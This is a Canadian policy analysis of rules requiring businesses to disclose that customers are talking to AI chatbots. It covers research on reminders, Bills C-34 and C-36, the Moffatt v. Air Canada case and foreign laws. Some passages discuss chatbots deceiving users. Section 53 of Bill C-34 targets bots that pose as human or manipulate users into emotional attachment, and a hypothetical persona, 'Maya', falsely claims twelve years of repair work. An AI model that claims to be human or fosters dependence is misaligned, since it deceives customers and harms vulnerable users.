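Users of companion chatbots mostly know what they are talking to, so reminders need a justification other than informing them. Lawmakers in places such as New York and California hope that regular reminders will keep users from becoming too attached. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against this approach.

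The researchers argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them, tease them or spread their secrets around a school or workplace. Confiding creates closeness, so a reminder that the chatbot is not human may reinforce one of the reasons for the attachment. Laestadius also says that an isolated person could end up "feel[ing] even more alone" when told that their one source of support is not a person, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They do not reject reminders altogether, and expect less risk in less emotionally intense conversations. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want research into the ideal phrasing.

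Teenagers' accounts fit part of this argument. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. Users wrote about comfort and recognition, but also about dependence and trouble at school. Some felt guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress even though they knew the companion was artificial. People who post about a companion are probably more attached to it than most users, and the posts cannot show how these teenagers would have felt with more or fewer reminders.

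Labels had more effect in two randomized studies with 492 students, reported by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. The students spent 15 minutes trading answers to questions with an unseen partner. Either humans or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. On emotional topics, students felt closer to the AI than to real people when they believed it was human. When the researchers labelled the partner as AI, students wrote shorter replies and felt less close, though some closeness still developed.

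A label can thus slow the start of a relationship with a stranger. This supports a clear notice at sign-up, particularly if the companion has a human name and a life story. But it is weak evidence of how repeated reminders would affect someone who has talked to the same companion for six months, because the students saw one label in one session. The researchers also excluded anyone with mental health difficulties, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

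None of these studies randomly assigned companion users to receive repeated reminders, so it is still unclear whether such reminders help or harm. A regulator that requires them now could at least leave the wording and interval out of the law, so that it can change both when trial results come in. The two researchers would like reminders to pause when they could do harm. The company would then have to detect distress, which means analyzing very private conversations more closely.

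### What this supports in Canadian customer service

For an ordinary support chat, the evidence supports showing a short, plainly worded notice on the screen before the first message, followed by the one or two facts most likely to change what the customer does. The notice itself has reasonable support, since people registered such notices and the page before the pizza chat did not reduce trust. Support for adding the facts is less direct, because it comes mainly from a political experiment in which people learned a chatbot's purpose. None of these experimenters measured whether a customer who reads that a chatbot cannot set prices then confirms the price with an employee.

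The results may not apply to Canada for other reasons too. Many of the participants were volunteers or paid members of survey panels with nothing at stake, and over 90% of those in the first two pizza experiments knew that the delivery service was fictitious. A Canadian disputing a phone bill is in a hurry, possibly angry, and can't just close the chat. They will also see the same notice again, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their successful notice may become less effective as people get used to it. Many Canadian companies would need wording that works in both English and French, and a term that is clear in one language may be vague in the other.

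The largest gap in the evidence is telephone support. Companies called Luo's customers and Xu's truck drivers, whereas someone who phones an airline about a cancelled flight has already decided to talk. That caller may care less about whether a person or an AI answers, or may care more because so much depends on the call. An airline or bank could test this fairly cheaply by randomly giving callers one of two notices and counting how many ask for an employee, how many get their problem solved and how many complain later.

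### Why companies may prefer to stay vague

If disclosure cut sales as much as it did in the 2019 study, a company whose unidentified chatbot closed 100 sales would close about 20 after telling customers what it was. The Fox School of Business (2020), where Luo teaches, promoted the research with a headline to the effect that chatbots can improve sales if the company does not reveal them. A firm that discloses plainly also risks losing business to a competitor that calls its chatbot a "virtual assistant". A rule that binds both firms removes that disadvantage, which is one reason an honest company might welcome regulation.

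Companies have reasons both to disclose their use of AI and to hide it. ISED notes that some advertise their AI because they think it makes them look advanced. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that hiding AI use and being exposed later erodes trust even more than disclosing it does. That risk deters a company from secrecy only if it expects customers to find out, and many customers never will.

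Companies that disclose have a reason to disclose only the minimum. In the political experiment, the AI label did not make participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. Telling them the chatbot's purpose as well protected them best, but it also led them to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a statement of purpose depends on what the company chooses to report, and they argue for making such statements binding and open to audit.

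The fall in sales can also be read as evidence in favour of disclosure. If customers did not care whether a machine was calling, telling them would not have changed what they bought. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a prejudice against machines, since the chatbots were objectively competent. But customers may have reasons unrelated to competence, such as wanting to deal with someone who can answer for a promise, or disliking automated sales calls. They are entitled to act on a preference even if the seller considers it irrational. Disclosure did not necessarily leave them better off, because some may have turned down a product that would have suited them.

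The same experiment shows why a rule would have to specify when disclosure must happen. Sellers have a reason to prefer a late notice because it preserved more of the sales, but by then customers may already have made up their minds.

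## Canadian rules that already apply or are before Parliament

ISED's last question about chatbots was whether existing market practices and laws are enough. Companies have commercial reasons to keep a notice vague or late, so the answer depends largely on the law. No federal statute currently requires a business to tell customers that they are chatting with a machine. Several narrower rules come close to requiring this, and two bills would add to them, but an ordinary shop's chatbot might not be covered by any of them.

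### The Code

The Code is Canada's closest equivalent to a notice rule for chatbots. Companies that sign it commit to clearly and prominently identifying any AI system they manage that people could mistake for a human. According to ISED, this includes taking concrete steps to make users aware that they are communicating with AI. A dealership that had signed and followed the Code would have identified Quinn as AI.

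The commitment applies to the "manager" of a system, the Code's term for a firm that puts the system into operation, controls access to it and monitors it. In the discussion paper's terms, this is usually the deployer, so a shop could sign the Code even if it bought its chatbot from a supplier. Most signatories have been technology companies, such as Cohere and Telus. By the spring of 2025, fewer than 50 organizations had signed.

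A signatory that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the Code. ISED's *What We Heard*, a summary of the 2023 consultation on the Code, reports that some participants doubted whether firms would adhere to a voluntary document. Others worried that small businesses could not manage measures such as several layers of safeguards. This concern applies less to a chatbot label, which costs little once a company knows where it is using AI.

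ISED meant the Code to fill the gap until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act came into force. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments to the act that would have made a similar duty binding, requiring that people be told they were not talking to a human if they could reasonably believe they were. The act died with Bill C-27, so the commitment in the Code remained voluntary.

### Notices about decisions in Ontario and Quebec

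Since January 1, 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more employees that use AI to screen, assess or select applicants have had to say so in their public job postings. The Working for Workers Four Act added this duty to the province's Employment Standards Act. Banks, airlines and telecom companies, which are among the country's largest employers, are generally exempt because federal law governs their employment practices.

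The regulation defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. But the statement can be very short, because the employer does not have to name the program, explain what it measures or offer a review by a person. Applicants learn before applying that AI is involved, which is the right time, but they get almost no information they can act on.

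The rule also does little to help applicants recognize a recruiting chatbot when they are talking to one. Suppose a warehouse uses a chatbot to ask candidates about their availability and reject those who cannot work weekends. The chatbot is screening applicants, so the job posting must disclose the use of AI. But the rule does not require the chatbot to identify itself when the conversation starts, and a candidate who has forgotten the disclosure may think a recruiter is asking the questions.

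Quebec's rule covers more kinds of decisions and gives people more information. Since September 2023, section 12.1 of the province's private-sector privacy act has applied to any business that uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The business must tell the person about the automation by the time it communicates the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used, the person's right to have that information corrected, and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The business must give the person a chance to present their views to an employee who can review the decision.

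These rights are much more useful than a label to someone whose loan application a program has rejected. If the lender had the wrong income on file, the applicant can find that out, correct it and put their case to a human. Quebec's privacy regulator can fine businesses that fail to give the notice or the chance to respond up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The word "exclusively" weakens the duty. If a program recommends a refusal and an employee approves it, the decision no longer rests on automated processing alone. A business could try to avoid the duty by having an employee click through a hundred recommendations an hour. It is debatable whether such a token review would be enough, but a customer would have trouble finding out how much time the employee spent on it.

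Section 12.1 also applies even when little is at stake. A chatbot that looks up a Quebec customer's order history and refuses a refund without human involvement has probably made a decision that the section covers, even if the refund was for a $30 lamp. The shop would have to tell the customer that the decision was automated, which it could do in the message refusing the refund. If the chatbot only answered questions about opening hours, the shop would not have to give notice.

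Public bodies have their own rules. Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, for example, requires AI accountability frameworks in the provincial public sector. A federal directive requires departments to give notice before making certain decisions with automated systems. Neither applies to a private company's customer service.

### Which chatbots Bill C-34 would regulate

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) is the only one of the two bills that deals with chatbots posing as people. To count as a "chatbot service", an AI system must meet five conditions:

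- It communicates over the Internet.
- It is available on a website or through an application that the public in Canada can access.
- It gives adaptive, human-like answers in a conversational format.
- It is capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship over several interactions or sessions, such as friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support.
- Its developer or operator has not fully predetermined its responses.

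The fourth condition matters most for customer service. It depends on what the system can do, regardless of what the company intended. Companion apps clearly meet it, as do general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use as a confidant. A shop's chatbot is harder to classify. If it runs on a large language model with few restrictions, a determined customer might be able to get it to act like a friend. If the shop has limited it to orders and returns, and it remembers nothing from earlier conversations, the shop would have a good argument that it falls outside the definition.

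The other conditions leave gaps too. A phone system may not communicate over the Internet in the bill's sense, and may not be available on a website or through an app. Quinn began with an inquiry on the dealership's website but negotiated by text message, so even that case is uncertain.

A system that meets all five conditions may still not be regulated. The government would set a user threshold by regulation, possibly a different one for each type of chatbot, and the main duties would apply only to services at or above it. The government could designate a smaller service if satisfied that it poses a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada. It could also exclude systems that exclusively serve a purpose named in the regulations. Customer support is an obvious candidate, though the bill does not mention it.

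### Posing as a human or a professional

Under section 53, the operator of a regulated chatbot would have to take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" of several harmful behaviours. The first is posing as a human in a way likely to mislead a user, or otherwise being deceptive about being an AI system. This clearly covers a companion chatbot that claims to be a human nurse, or a support chatbot that answers "yes" when a customer asks whether it is a person.

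The bill is less clear about a chatbot that never says whether it is human. If it has a neutral name, it may not be "posing" as anything, even if some users assume it is human. The Digital Safety Commission, the regulator the bill would create, could decide that this is "otherwise being deceptive". But the drafters used more direct language elsewhere in the bill when they wanted a label. Social media companies would have to "label" certain realistic AI-generated images and recordings, as well as some harmful posts that bots have spread. The chatbot provisions contain no such requirement. An operator might satisfy section 53 by training its chatbot never to claim to be human and to answer honestly when asked, in which case users would be told only if they asked.

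The government could close this gap through section 54, which lets it prescribe specific measures against each harmful behaviour. For example, a regulation could require a notice before the first message. Until such a regulation exists, operators will have to judge what is adequate. The bill lists factors that the Commission must weigh when it assesses social media companies' measures against harmful content, including the size of the service and the operator's technical and financial capacity, but it has no similar list for chatbots.

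The provision on licensed professionals applies only when a chatbot poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, gives advice based on that deception, and a user could reasonably be expected to rely on the advice. It doesn't cover a chatbot that recommends a dose of medication without claiming to be licensed, even if the advice is bad, or one that plays a doctor in an obviously fictional story.

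Section 53 also covers manipulative techniques that encourage emotional attachment in ways that may lead users to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. This provision may matter more for companion chatbots than the rule on posing as a human. The bill addresses how the companion behaves and does not require periodic reminders.

Operators would have to publish user guidelines describing their measures, let users flag a chatbot that has posed as a human, provide a contact person for complaints, and keep records showing whether they comply. The Western Standard reports that the maximum penalty is the greater of $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue. For large AI companies, these duties could be more effective than a rule that only requires a label, because they would give the Commission evidence of how a chatbot behaves after the first message.

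As of December 5, 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which changes succeed. The proposals MediaPolicy.ca describes mostly concern the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, the content of safety plans and the definition of hate speech, and chatbots have received much less attention.

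The duties will take time to come into effect even after Parliament passes the bill, because the government would bring the act into force by order and many details depend on regulations. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who told the House that the government expected to need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and issue rules or guidance. On that timeline, if the bill became law in the spring of 2027, the chatbot rules would be working in 2028 at the earliest.

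### Bill C-36 and significant decisions

Bill C-36 would replace the rules in PIPEDA, the current federal law, on how private-sector organizations handle personal information. ISED says the bill would require greater transparency about how automated decision systems use personal information to make significant decisions. It contains no separate AI statute, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out, so it does not revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

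DLA Piper (2026) notes that C-36, like C-27, requires organizations to disclose their use of automated decision systems, although it words the threshold differently. C-27's privacy provisions covered predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have a significant impact on a person. Unlike Quebec's rule, they included systems that only assist a human but excluded trivial decisions.

Such a rule would most clearly apply to a bank that scores mortgage applications or an insurer that uses a program to assess claims. A chatbot that answers questions about delivery makes no decision about anyone, and refusing a $30 refund is unlikely to count as significant. Quinn might have qualified because it used a customer's loan balance to set its offer. But under C-27 an organization could meet its general disclosure duty with a plain-language account of its practices, which would normally appear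 in a privacy policy. If companies can comply with C-36 in the same way, they could meet the law's transparency requirements without a customer learning that they are texting with software.

According to Gowling WLG, the maximum administrative penalty would be the greater of $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, and the maximum for certain offences would be the greater of $25 million or 5%. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector privacy regulation from the Privacy Commissioner.

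The progress of Bill C-36 is harder to establish than that of C-34. Solomon introduced it on June 15, 2026, and the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) listed it at second reading that summer, with no debate yet held. As of September 19, its outcome still depended on the fall session (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Even if it passes, it is unlikely to affect businesses soon, as Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the expected start at about 2030.

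### Moffatt v. Air Canada

General law applies to chatbots even though it doesn't mention them. The Air Canada case is the best-known Canadian example. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could travel first and claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on his ticket.

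This was wrong. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and later a return ticket for $845.38. He applied for the reduction within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to have it updated, but the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, and asked for about $880.

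Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot, though interactive, is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site.

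The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one page of its website more than another, or why they should have to check the chatbot's answers against the rest of the site. A third defence relied on the airline's tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but it failed because Air Canada had not submitted the relevant part.

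Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. A customer making this claim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them inaccurate information, and that they reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. In February 2024 he awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision does not bind other courts or tribunals, and Air Canada presented a thin defence, with no evidence about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show careful testing might defend itself better against a negligence claim. Still, the decision's central point is persuasive. A company that chooses a chatbot to answer its customers gets the savings and can find the errors far more easily than they can.

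The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a wrong answer, so the case established nothing about disclosure. Both sides accepted that he had not been chatting with an employee, and the result would have been the same if Air Canada had labelled every message as coming from a chatbot. A customer who gets correct answers from a chatbot presented as a human has lost no money, and so has nothing to claim for under this kind of law.

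### Misleading customers by staying silent

Laws against misleading marketing come closer to addressing the problem. The federal Competition Act prohibits businesses from promoting a product or their own interests with representations to the public that are false or misleading "in a material respect". Courts consider the general impression as well as the literal meaning. For companies, penalties can reach the greater of $10 million and three times the benefit they gained, or 3% of worldwide revenue if that benefit cannot reasonably be determined. The Competition Bureau enforces the rule, and since June 2025 private parties have also been able to ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases.

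A chatbot called "Emily", with a photograph of a smiling woman and the line "Emily is typing", could easily create the general impression that Emily is a real person. That impression is misleading in a material respect if it is likely to affect what customers do. Luo and colleagues' finding that early disclosure sharply reduced sales would help the Bureau show this, although a company could reply that people asking about a late parcel only want to know where it is.

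An unnamed chat window with no photograph is a weaker case, because the business has represented very little. Provincial consumer law can help with omissions. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act forbids merchants from leaving out an important fact in a representation to a consumer, and Ontario's legislation treats failing to state a material fact as deceptive if the omission deceives or tends to deceive. A court could find that the identity of the other party is such a fact, at least when a customer is negotiating a price, but probably not when the customer is asking about opening hours.

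These arguments seem to be untested in Canada against a chatbot that merely stays silent about being software. They also depend on someone complaining, and a customer who never discovers that Emily is software has no reason to complain. Enforcement would probably begin with cases that go wrong for other reasons, as Quinn's did.

Competition law could also give the Code some force. A company that advertises itself as a signatory while running unlabelled chatbots is making a false claim to the public about its conduct. That would leave it in a worse legal position than if it had never signed.

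### An ordinary retailer's chatbot, rule by rule

Suppose a Canadian furniture chain's website has a chat window headed "Chat with us". The replies come from "Sam", a chatbot built on a large language model, which answers product questions, tracks orders and approves or refuses small refunds. Sam never says whether it is human or AI. It is not designed as a companion, and the chain has not signed the Code.

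| Rule | Status | Must Sam identify itself as AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | In use since 2023; voluntary | No, because the chain has not signed |
| Ontario hiring rule | In force | No, because Sam does not screen applicants |
| Quebec rule on automated decisions | In force | Only in part: the chain must disclose that a refund decision about a Quebec customer was fully automated |
| Competition and consumer protection law | In force | Not expressly; a human name or an important omission might be misleading |
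| Negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt | In force | No, but the chain may have to pay for Sam's mistakes |
| Bill C-34 | In committee | Probably not: Sam may fall outside the definition or below the user threshold |
| Bill C-36 | At second reading when last recorded in August 2026 | No, unless Sam makes significant decisions, and then perhaps only in a privacy policy |

No current rule clearly requires the chain to put "You are chatting with an AI system" above the first message. That will most likely still be true if both bills pass as drafted.

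Small changes to the facts would change some of the results. If a customer asks whether Sam is a person and Sam says yes, the chain has made a false statement, and the competition and consumer arguments become much stronger. If the chain uses Sam to negotiate the price of used furniture, the customer has more reason to care who is making the offer. If the chain had signed the Code, it would have promised to label Sam, because a customer could easily mistake it for an employee.

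Bill C-34 would apply to Sam, the chain's chatbot, only if three conditions were met. The regulator would have to conclude that Sam can simulate a sustained relationship, the government would have to set a low user threshold or designate Sam individually, and the regulations would have to leave customer service within the act's scope. The chain would then have to prevent Sam from deceiving people about what it is. It would have to show a notice at the start of a conversation only if a regulation required one or the Commission read section 53 as requiring one.

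Regulations could not fix all of this, because they could not cover chatbots outside the act's definition. To cover ordinary customer service, Parliament would have to widen the definition of a chatbot service while the bill is still in committee, or pass a separate notice rule. The Competition Bureau could more easily publish guidance on when an unlabelled chatbot is misleading, which would need no new statute and would apply to shops of every size. The guidance would probably be firmest on chatbots with human names and faces, and least certain on plain chat windows, such as one headed "Chat with us".

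## Who must give the notice, and how other jurisdictions decide it

A Canadian notice rule would have to name the business that gives the notice. ISED asked whether this should be the developer, the deployer or someone else. It noted that developers make design choices that affect how a chatbot responds, and that deployers may have similar control over the finished application. Other governments have already made this choice, and their answers differ.

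### The case for developers

A developer can build the notice in once for every customer. Suppose a developer supplies the same chat window to 4,000 shops. If the developer must give the notice, one team writes it, translates it and checks that it fits on a phone screen. If the shops must give it, 4,000 owners have to learn that the rule exists, and some never will. A regulator would also have one company to inspect instead of thousands if the duty fell on the developer.

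Developers also have the most control over how a chatbot answers a customer who asks whether it is human, because the answer depends largely on how they trained the model and on its built-in instructions. A shop can add its own instructions, but it can't retrain the model or test it in thousands of conversations.

But a developer often doesn't know how others will use its model. The same language model may sort invoices in a warehouse, draft emails for an office worker and answer the phone at a clinic, and only the clinic's callers need to be told that they are talking to a machine. A company that supplies text may not know that someone else's software is reading it aloud. And once people have downloaded and modified an open-source model, the original developer can't make a notice appear.

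### The case for deployers

The deployer knows whether customers write, text or phone, which languages they use and what the chatbot has authority to do. The most useful line in a notice is often the one about the chatbot's authority, and the model's developer can't write it. The BMW dealership, for example, was in a much better position than any software company to tell Giacomelli whether Quinn could set prices.

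The deployer also chooses the name, photograph and tone that can make a chatbot seem like an employee. It is the only company most customers can identify, so someone misled by a shop's chatbot will complain to the shop. A Canadian regulator can also enforce the rules against a Canadian shop more easily than against a developer abroad.

Making deployers give the notice also has drawbacks. Some don't know that a product they bought contains AI, and others can't change the chat window because the supplier decides what appears there.

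### A shop that gives a bought-in model its own name

Suppose a bicycle shop in Halifax subscribes to a chat service that its supplier built on a third company's language model. The shop names the chatbot Maya, adds a photograph and instructs it to write like a friendly mechanic.

If only developers have a duty to disclose, the supplier can meet it by delivering the chatbot with the label "AI system" above the chat. The shop can then hide the label in the settings because it thinks the label spoils the impression of a human assistant. Neither business has broken the rule, even though customers believe that Maya is a human employee.

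If only deployers have a duty, the shop leaves the words in place. A customer then continues the conversation by text message, where the words don't appear, and asks whether Maya is a real person. The model follows its instructions and replies that it has been fixing bicycles for 12 years. The shop is partly to blame for the persona, but it could not have tested how the model would handle that question, and the two companies that could have tested it had no duty to do so.

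A rule that made each business responsible for the part it controls would avoid both failures. The supplier would provide a notice for every channel it supports and ensure that no persona leads the chatbot to claim to be human. The shop would keep the notice on and give no instructions that contradict it. The usual objection to shared duties is that each side blames the other. The law could limit this by holding the business whose name the customer sees responsible for whether the notice appeared, and letting that business recover its losses from the supplier if the supplier's product was at fault.

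Colorado has adopted a similar division for automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2027, deployers there must notify people when automated decision-making technology materially influences decisions about things like jobs, loans and insurance. Developers must give deployers the information they reasonably need to do this. The state's draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require a company that builds another firm's technology into its own product to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation, and to pass it on to its customers.

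The Colorado law also voids contract terms that shift liability for unlawful discrimination. Canada might need a similar provision for chatbot notices, because a large supplier could otherwise use its standard contract to pass its share of the duty to a small shop.

### How foreign laws assign the duty

The EU places the duty on the "provider". Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that users are informed, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). A provider is usually the developer, but the act also counts a company that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. If the Halifax shop had commissioned Maya and sold to customers in France, it could be the provider without having written any code. If it had only subscribed to a finished service, the supplier would more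 likely be the provider.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that one organization can have several roles at once, and that Article 50 covers chatbots but does not explicitly apply to the general-purpose models they run on. The company that built Maya's language model would therefore probably not have to notify the shop's customers.

ISED's definition of a developer does not depend on whose name is on the product. A Canadian duty on "developers" in that sense would sometimes fall on the supplier, while the EU's duty would fall on the shop whose name is on the product. If Canada wants its rule to match the EU's, it will have to copy the EU's definition as well as the duty.

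American states mostly place the duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims stresses that this covers more than developers. New York's law applies to whoever operates or provides the companion. Maine regulates the business that uses a chatbot in trade, and Utah regulates the supplier dealing with the consumer. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both companies that develop AI and those that build it into their own products and services.

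Colorado's legislators widened the definition of an operator while the bill was before them. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026), as introduced, defined an operator as a person who develops a conversational AI service and makes it publicly available. According to the official summary of the final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), an operator can also be a company that offers such a service to a consumer. The draft rules would treat a sale or licence to a third party as making the service publicly available. A supplier that sells only to other businesses would then be covered, as would a business that offers a service it did not build.

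ISED's discussion paper needs correcting on Colorado. It groups the state with Maine as requiring developers or deployers to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI. That matches the 2024 Colorado AI Act, whose text is still in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1704* (2026). The act would have required the notice for any AI system intended to interact with consumers, unless the use of AI was obvious to a reasonable person. But Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the start date, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the original act will not take effect. Polis also signed a chatbot law on May 29, but it is narrower, so Colorado is no longer a precedent for a general duty to give notice.

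### Ordinary customer service is often exempt

The North American laws that place the most requirements on chatbot operators were written for companion chatbots. California's law covers chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), is narrower and covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude systems that businesses use only for customer service.

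Colorado's law applies to publicly accessible systems that primarily simulate human conversation. The law's exceptions include commerce-related assistance and services with a narrow focus, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The privacy think tank FPF (2026) asked the state to clarify the exemption for services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". A chatbot that only tracks parcels is presumably exempt, but one that sells running shoes and also discusses training, diet and injuries may not be.

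The word "only" in California's exclusion causes a similar problem, because a bank could lose the exemption by making its chatbot friendlier. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned before the governor signed the bill that it could cover business assistants with a secondary social use, such as a bank's "financial wellness" bot that helps customers manage stress and keeps encouraging them.

Bill C-34 also follows the companion model. Its definition resembles California's, but the bill leaves any exclusion for customer service to regulations. If Canada wants to match its nearest neighbours, the bill already largely does so.

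The rules that cover shops come from other jurisdictions. The EU rule applies to any chatbot that deals directly with people, unless it is obviously AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the meaning of "obvious" to matter especially in customer service. Maine's rule applies when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. South Korea requires advance notice that a product or service runs on generative AI, whether or not anyone would mistake it for a person. Utah requires the least of an ordinary shop, which must disclose its use of generative AI only if the customer clearly asks.

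California also has an older law, in force since 2019, against using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The law requires intent to deceive, so a shop that never thought about labelling its chatbot would probably not break it.

### One notice or many

The EU requires the notice by the first interaction at the latest. New York requires one at the start and repeats it during long interactions. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the opening notice need not appear more than once a day, but another must follow at least every three hours in a continuing interaction. A user who talks to a companion for seven hours without stopping would see three notices, at the start and after three and six hours. Someone who opens the app for ten minutes three times a day might see only one.

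California requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminders must also suggest taking a break. Adults must be notified only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. A companion app openly sold as AI could therefore have to give several notices a day to an adult in New York but none to an adult in Los Angeles.

Colorado will require operators to disclose "repetitively and responsively" to all users, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). "Responsively" presumably means when a user asks. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that, for minors, the draft rules would require the notice to stay visible throughout an on-screen conversation, in text at least as large as the rest of the interface. The draft also treats a conversation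 as continuous even if the user pauses or moves to another thread or chatbot profile.

Canada would have good reason to make an opening notice compatible with foreign rules, but much less reason to copy a three-hour reminder interval, because there is little evidence on reminders. If Canada required reminders anyway, a two-hour interval would force companies to run a separate timer for Canadians with no known benefit.

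### The rules side by side

The table gives the position as of December 5, 2026. Utah has two rows because its mental health chatbots have their own rule.

| Jurisdiction and start date | Disclosure trigger | Who must disclose | Timing | Main exceptions | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, August 2, 2026 | AI system intended to interact directly with people | Provider | By the first interaction | Obvious from context; some law enforcement systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
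| South Korea, January 22, 2026 | Product or service based on generative or "high-impact" AI | Companies that develop AI or offer products using it | In advance | Obvious from the product's name or display; internal use | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| California, January 1, 2026 | Companion chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person; always for known minors | Operator of the platform | No set time for adults; at least every three hours for known minors | Bots used only for customer service; some game bots and smart speakers | Injured users can sue for their losses or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
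| New York, November 5, 2025 | Any interaction with an AI companion | Operator or provider of the companion | At the start, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | Customer service; productivity tools; internal use | Up to US$15,000 per day |
| Colorado, January 1, 2027 | Public AI service that primarily simulates human conversation | Developer that releases it, or company that offers it | Repeatedly and responsively | Include commerce-related help and narrow topics | Action by the attorney general for a deceptive trade practice |
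| Maine, September 2025 | Chatbot in trade that may mislead a reasonable consumer | Business using it | No set time, but clear and conspicuous | None separate from the trigger | Action under the state's unfair trade practices law |
| Utah, consumer transactions, May 2024, amended May 2025 | Consumer clearly asks; also high-risk dealings with licensed professionals | Supplier or professional using the AI | On request; at the start for professionals | Protection from enforcement if the AI identifies itself at the start and throughout | Fines of up to US$2,500 per violation |
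| Utah, mental health chatbots, May 2025 | Any use of the chatbot | Supplier of the chatbot | Before first use, after seven days away, and on request | Scripted tools; services that only connect users to a human therapist | Fines of up to US$2,500 per violation |

The penalties also differ. In New York, only an action by the attorney general can lead to the daily penalty, which could reach US$450,000 after 30 days, according to the State Senate's *Enforcement*. California lets users sue, but only if the violation injured them.

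Utah's protection from enforcement is worth Canada's attention. The law requires very little of most businesses, but one that labels its chatbot throughout a conversation doesn't have to worry about whether a customer's question was clear enough to count as a request for disclosure. This gives small firms a simple way to protect themselves from enforcement without hiring a lawyer.

### Early evidence on compliance

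ISED wrote in July that these obligations are recent and that their practical effects "remain to be seen". CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that most EU and national enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, so regulators have had them for only four months. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. South Korea's government promised at least a year without fines, which runs to late January 2027, and Colorado's duties have not yet taken effect.

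The reports that some states will collect aren't designed to record whether users saw an AI notice or whether it changed what they did. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for conversations about suicide. Colorado's annual reports also concern suicide and self-harm protocols. A Canadian regulator could learn more by asking the chatbots of 200 retailers whether they are human, recording the answers, and repeating the exercise a year after a rule took effect.

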